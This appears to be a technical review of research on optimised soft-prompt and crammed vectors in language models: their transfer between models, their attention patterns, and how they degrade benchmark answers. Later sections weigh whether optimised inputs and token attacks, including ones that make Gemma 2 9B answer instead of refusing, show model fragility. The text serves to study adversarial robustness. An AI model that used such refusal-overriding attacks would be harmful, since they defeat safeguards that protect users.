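Text can move between models because each model looks up its own vectors for the tokens. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 evil twins from Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate whether each reply answered the original instruction. Vicuna-7B itself received the top rating for 71 of them, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36.

Some of this success may come from readable fragments in the twins, since they began as GPT-4's suggestions and a few key words could be enough for a model to answer well. Results were less favourable in a test on the Pythia models, where the searches began with arbitrary tokens. Twins optimised on the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 19.7 for twins optimised on the larger model directly. Twins optimised on the larger model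 averaged 18.0 on the smaller one, compared with 13.3 for twins optimised on the smaller model directly.

A soft prompt has no lookup step to adapt it to a new model. If the models have different widths, as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B do, the vector also has the wrong number of dimensions for the new model.

Equal width is not enough for a soft prompt to transfer either, because the order of the numbers in a vector is arbitrary. If someone copies a model, swaps the first two columns of its embedding table, and makes the matching swap everywhere in the network that reads or writes those positions, the copy responds to every text exactly as before. But a soft prompt made for the original now has two numbers in the wrong places for the copy, and reordering all the columns would scramble it further, so the two models can respond differently to the same soft prompt.

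There is no reason to expect separately trained models to arrange their embeddings in the same way. Because they share many tokens, one could use those tokens to fit a conversion between their embedding tables. The conversion would be least reliable far from the token embeddings, which is where Bailey and colleagues found soft prompts. Direct transfer is more likely to work with a fine-tuned version of the same model, since it starts with the same embeddings. Text obtained by a method such as SALVE can be entered into any model, but it has to be tested there like any other prompt.

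### From a working vector to a working text

Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt, so if no soft prompt of a given length can produce an output, no text prompt of that length can either. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such soft prompt exists, because the optimiser may have missed one.

Restricting the search to a small random subspace removes the theoretical guarantee that the search space contains a solution whenever some text produces the chosen output. The vectors of that text will usually lie outside the subspace, which may then contain no solution.

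A vector is more likely to have a short text equivalent when its target contains little information. A text that had the same effect as one of Kuratov and colleagues' book-passage vectors would need hundreds of tokens, but a single sentence could be enough to create a preference for cats. The only way to confirm that a particular sentence works is to run the model on it.

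## Measurements of what an optimised vector does inside the model

Tarasov and colleagues studied crammed vectors, each optimised to make a frozen model reproduce a text. They placed these vectors at the front of the input and recorded how much attention each one received. They also tested whether the model could still answer questions, and cut the vector off from chosen layers to find where it acted.

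### Attention and its default target

Attention moves information between positions in the input. At each position, a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the position's query against the key at that position and each earlier key, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. If the first position has a weight of 0.4, its value makes up 40% of that average.

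The first position normally gets a lot of attention weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 20–50% for some heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer), even when the first token only marks the start of the text. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so when no position is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first position is always available. Researchers call such a position an attention sink but disagree about its role. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, and other work that finds useful information in it.

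A crammed vector sits in the first position, before the start marker. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start marker with the sixteenth token and found that attention sinks, tokens that attract heavy attention, formed at both the marker and the token that took its place. A crammed vector could therefore attract heavy attention because of its position alone.

### How much attention the vector draws

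Tarasov and colleagues report that the crammed vector receives 20–60% of the attention in some layers. They describe these as intermediate layers, but also write that the layers that attend to it most are late in the network. The table shows averages over all layers. The correlation compares the vector's share of attention in each layer with the first token's usual share in the same layer.

| Model | First token of ordinary text | Crammed vector | Correlation across layers |
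|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% | 38.1% | 0.41 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.5% | 49.9% | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24.0% | 37.4% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.05 |

Pythia is the only model in which the vector draws more attention than the first token normally does. In SmolLM2, the vector seems to have taken over the role of the usual attention sink, since its share of attention rises and falls in the same layers as the sink's. In Gemma, it draws very little attention but still makes the model reproduce more than 200 tokens. A large share of attention is therefore not unusual, and cramming does not require it. The paper does not report how much attention a random vector in the same position draws, which would be the natural control.

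In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the start marker lowered the vector's share of attention from 38% to 19%, but the mean length of the reproduced text rose from 1,064 to 1,412 tokens. This is another reason to doubt that attention explains the vector's power. However, the comparison seems to be based on ten passages, and removing the marker had little effect on the reproduced length in Pythia and SmolLM2.

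Prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors at every layer, often had a weaker effect on attention than a crammed vector did. The trained prefix drew 36% of the attention in SmolLM2-1.7B, compared with 50% for a crammed vector, and 27% in the smallest SmolLM2 model, compared with 61%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the prefix drew more than the crammed vector, 23% compared with 16%. The two sets of measurements may also differ in other ways, because the share for ordinary text in the smallest SmolLM2 model is 42% in one set and 74% in the other.

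Tarasov and colleagues infer that the concentration of attention depends on the training objective. But the prefix-tuning runs they describe in detail were also trained to reproduce text. If the attention figures come from similar runs, the difference is in where the vectors enter the model, not in the training objective.

### Answering questions with the vector in place

To look for side effects, Tarasov and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. For each question, they optimised a vector to reproduce the question's text, then placed the vector in front of the unchanged text. They took the option with the lowest loss per token as the model's answer. The table shows the results for vectors made by progressive cramming.

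| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, with vector | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so Llama lost more than half of its margin over chance on both tests, though the paper calls the drop moderate.

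In each pair, the text-only score includes every question, while the score with the vector includes only those whose text the vector reproduced perfectly. For Llama on HellaSwag, the percentages correspond to 317 correct answers out of 512 with text only and 204 out of 500 with the vector. Even if the model had answered all 12 excluded questions correctly with text only, its text-only score on the other 500 would be 61.0%, so excluding them can't explain a gap of 20 points.

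On ARC-Easy, 501 of 512 questions remain, and leaving out 11 can't explain the drop either. The published text-only score of 63.54% is not possible on 512 questions, since 325 correct answers give 63.48% and 326 give 63.67%. It may cover a somewhat different set of questions or average several runs. Gemma is missing from the table because progressive cramming with that model perfectly reproduced none of the HellaSwag texts and only 32 of the ARC-Easy texts.

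For SmolLM2, Tarasov and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting only perfectly reproduced texts. HellaSwag accuracy with the vector was 36.05% on those texts and 36.14% on all texts.

A vector trained to reproduce a passage makes the model worse at continuing it, probably because the loss depends only on the probability of each word in the question's text. The answers come after that text, so a vector can make the right ending improbable without increasing the loss.

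### The MMLU collapse and its control

Tarasov and colleagues also had the models write answers to 512 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Each prompt contained five worked examples followed by the question. In one condition, a vector replaced the examples and the question stayed as text. In another, the vector encoded both. The control used a random vector instead of an optimised one.

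| Model | Text only | Vector for the examples | Vector for the whole prompt | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 48.1% | 0% | 62.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.1% | 56.1% | 0% | 59.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.2% | 21.3% | 4.8% | 27.0% |

With a vector for the whole prompt, Llama, Gemma and SmolLM2 produced no answers that the scoring program could read. Tarasov and colleagues contrast this with the results from the random vector and conclude that the optimised vector specifically disrupts the model.

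The two conditions probably differ in more than the vector. The question's text must have been present with the random vector, because Llama could not have scored 62.7% without reading it. With the vector for the whole prompt, the text was apparently absent. The appendix says that the models can still answer when ordinary tokens follow the vector, and contrasts this with the whole-prompt condition. But one table caption mentions ordinary tokens after the vector without distinguishing between conditions, so the description is not entirely clear.

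If no text followed the vector, successful cramming should produce a score of zero. The vector was trained to make the model write out the prompt, beginning with the first worked example. If the model starts writing out the examples instead of answering the question, its output would fail the scoring program even if its knowledge were undamaged.

Replacing only the examples is a fairer test, since the question remains as text. Llama lost 15 points but still gave a readable answer every time. SmolLM2 lost 5 points, hardly more than the 4 it lost with a random vector, and Gemma's loss of 2 points is within the uncertainty of a 512-question test. Some of Llama's loss may come from no longer having the examples in a usable form, rather than from the vector itself. A run with neither examples nor vector would separate the two causes, but the paper doesn't report one.

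The random vector helps rule out the explanation that pushing the start marker into second place is harmful in itself. Some models do depend heavily on the marker. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model trained with the marker always in first place had a loss of 2.69 with it and 7.56 without it. But a random vector also pushes the marker into second place, and Llama lost only half a point with one.

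### Cutting the vector off layer by layer

Tarasov and colleagues used attention knockout to test whether a layer contributes to the damage, because the vector's share of attention in that layer doesn't show this. At chosen layers, they removed the vector from the softmax, so that its weight became zero and the other positions shared all the weight. The vector is in the first position, which never takes in information from later tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, and can affect them only when they attend to it. Masking that attention therefore removes all of the vector's direct influence at that layer.

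They ran three versions on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and measured both text reproduction under teacher forcing and accuracy on HellaSwag:

- **One layer at a time.** Masking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced the accuracy of the reproduced text. HellaSwag accuracy stayed at its reduced level or recovered slightly. Masking one of the late layers, where the vector draws the most attention, changed neither measure much.
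- **From the first layer upwards.** HellaSwag accuracy returned to its text-only level once the first several layers were masked, while the model lost the ability to reproduce the text.
- **From the last layer downwards.** HellaSwag accuracy stayed near its reduced level across most of the network and recovered only when the masking reached the early layers.

If every layer is masked, the vector has no effect at all, so both cumulative versions must end at the text-only score. The informative part is how soon they get there. Call the first several layers "early" and all the others "late". There are four simple possibilities for how the damage arises, and each predicts a different pair of results:

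| The damage requires | After masking the early layers | After masking the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the vector in early layers | Repaired | Remains |
| Attention to the vector in late layers | Remains | Repaired |
| Attention in both | Repaired | Repaired |
| Attention in either one | Remains | Remains |

The experiment matches the top row. With the early layers masked, accuracy was normal even though the late layers could still attend to the vector, so late attention was not enough to cause the damage. The damage remained when only the late layers were masked, so late attention was not necessary either. Early attention can have a lasting effect because each layer adds its results to the hidden states of the text, and later layers work from those altered states even when they can't attend to the vector.

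Masking many late layers at once also tests for a harmful effect that several of them produce redundantly. The single-layer test would miss such an effect because the unmasked layers would still produce it.

Tarasov and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. They conclude that the late concentration of attention is a symptom of cramming and does not cause the damage. The evidence that it does not cause the damage is strong. Calling it a symptom is a slightly stronger claim, because it implies that the early disruption produces the late attention. One could test this by masking the early layers and checking whether late attention to the vector falls. If it stayed the same, the vector might be acting as an ordinary attention sink in the late layers.

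In a summary for general readers, Tarasov and colleagues say that the vector preserves no usable meaning and mostly hijacks the model's attention. Their knockout results fit the claim about attention badly, unless "attention" means attention in the early layers alone. The claim about meaning also needs a baseline that they don't report, a run with neither text nor vector. With the vector and no text, SmolLM2 scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that difference may come from endings that are implausible in any context, and the baseline would show how much.

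### Sensitivity to the surface of the text

In their lower-case experiment, Tarasov and colleagues found that the optimiser's path changed. They take this as evidence that cramming depends on the exact tokens rather than on meaning, because one might expect texts with the same meaning to have similar vectors if a vector encoded meaning.

That experiment used one passage and one model. The same text can produce nearly perpendicular vectors, so getting a different vector for a lower-case text is weak evidence about whether meaning affected the result.

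Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) compared many more variants in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*. They used the two-vector method of Mezentsev and Oseledets, in which one vector appears once and copies of another fill the remaining positions. For each text they made six versions with typing errors and nine paraphrases, optimised a new pair of vectors for every version in Llama-3.2-1B, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The repeated vectors for versions of the same text tended to cluster, while the single vectors clustered much less. At least one of the two vectors therefore seems to encode some of the text's meaning. The evidence is visual, though, and some of the clustering may reflect vocabulary, because paraphrases share many words.

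### From steerability to fragility

In these experiments, a few numbers in the input can override a model's behaviour, which may suggest that the behaviour is fragile. Alternatively, the optimiser may have found an input that no text could produce, in which case the result is weak evidence about the model in ordinary use. The argument for fragility depends on several separate claims, some better supported than others.

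The claim that steering needs only a few numbers is doubtful for an exact text, because 256 coordinates in a frozen subspace were enough for fewer than nine tokens on average. It is more plausible for a change such as answering instead of refusing, where Easley and Farquhar's attacks often worked with 112 adjustable coordinates at each position.

Another possibility is that the vector overrides something the model would otherwise do. Ordinary cramming doesn't test this, because the vector determines what the model writes and the input contains no competing instruction. Cramming also doesn't need much learned behaviour, since it still partly worked in a model with random layers. The HellaSwag and ARC-Easy results are better evidence, because the input included the question and the model answered it less well.

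The argument also assumes that such inputs could arise in use, and on this point the rival reading is stronger. Someone who can enter only text cannot supply such a vector, and its nearest tokens may not have the same effect. Such a vector is also unlikely to arise by accident, because random vectors did little harm on MMLU and the optimiser took up to thousands of gradient steps to find a harmful one. An attacker with the weights could supply the vector, but could also retrain the model.

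The rival reading does not show that the model is safe from text attacks. Attacks made of real tokens test that directly, and Easley and Farquhar's succeeded more than half the time against the released Gemma 2 9B. That result is evidence of fragility that does not depend on experiments with optimised vectors.

### A fragile model or a fragile solution

A model is fragile if a small or easily found change to its input disrupts its normal behaviour, whereas a solution is fragile if a small change to the vector stops it from working. A fragile solution can be a sign of a less fragile model, because the smaller the region of vectors that work, the less likely anyone is to find it without a precise search.

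Several measurements show that exact-text solutions are fragile. The region that reproduces a text shrinks as the text grows, and just changing the order in which the software adds numbers can spoil the output. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this fragility more directly by adding noise to one of their two vectors, scaled to between 5% and 100% of the vector's length. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and the decline was similar for all four kinds of noise.

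The HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU scores are instead evidence about the model's fragility. They show that certain vectors can disrupt its answers and that a random vector usually disrupts them much less. The knockout experiment shows where the disruption occurs but doesn't measure how easily it arises. The attention shares show little about either kind of fragility without a figure for random vectors to compare them with.

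These results don't show how precise a vector must be to do damage. The single-layer knockouts hint that the region of harmful vectors is much larger than the region that reproduces the text, because masking one early layer spoiled the reproduction but left HellaSwag accuracy close to its reduced level. A direct test would add increasing noise to a crammed vector and track both reproduction and HellaSwag accuracy. If HellaSwag accuracy recovered as soon as reproduction failed, the damage would depend on a precise vector. If it stayed low, many imprecise vectors would be harmful and the model would look more fragile.

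The damage may also be specific to vectors trained to reproduce exact text. A prompt tuned for a task is trained with the user's input present and the loss computed on the answer, so a vector that stopped the model from using that input would do badly in training. A task-tuned prompt could still harm performance on other tasks, which Tarasov and colleagues did not test.

One experiment on crammed vectors in SmolLM2 added the penalty that keeps hidden states close to their usual values to the objective. The model reproduced a 32-token opening from the vector and then continued freely. A second language model judged the continuation coherent in 10 of 16 cases with the penalty and 8 of 16 without it. This difference is too small to show that the penalty helped.
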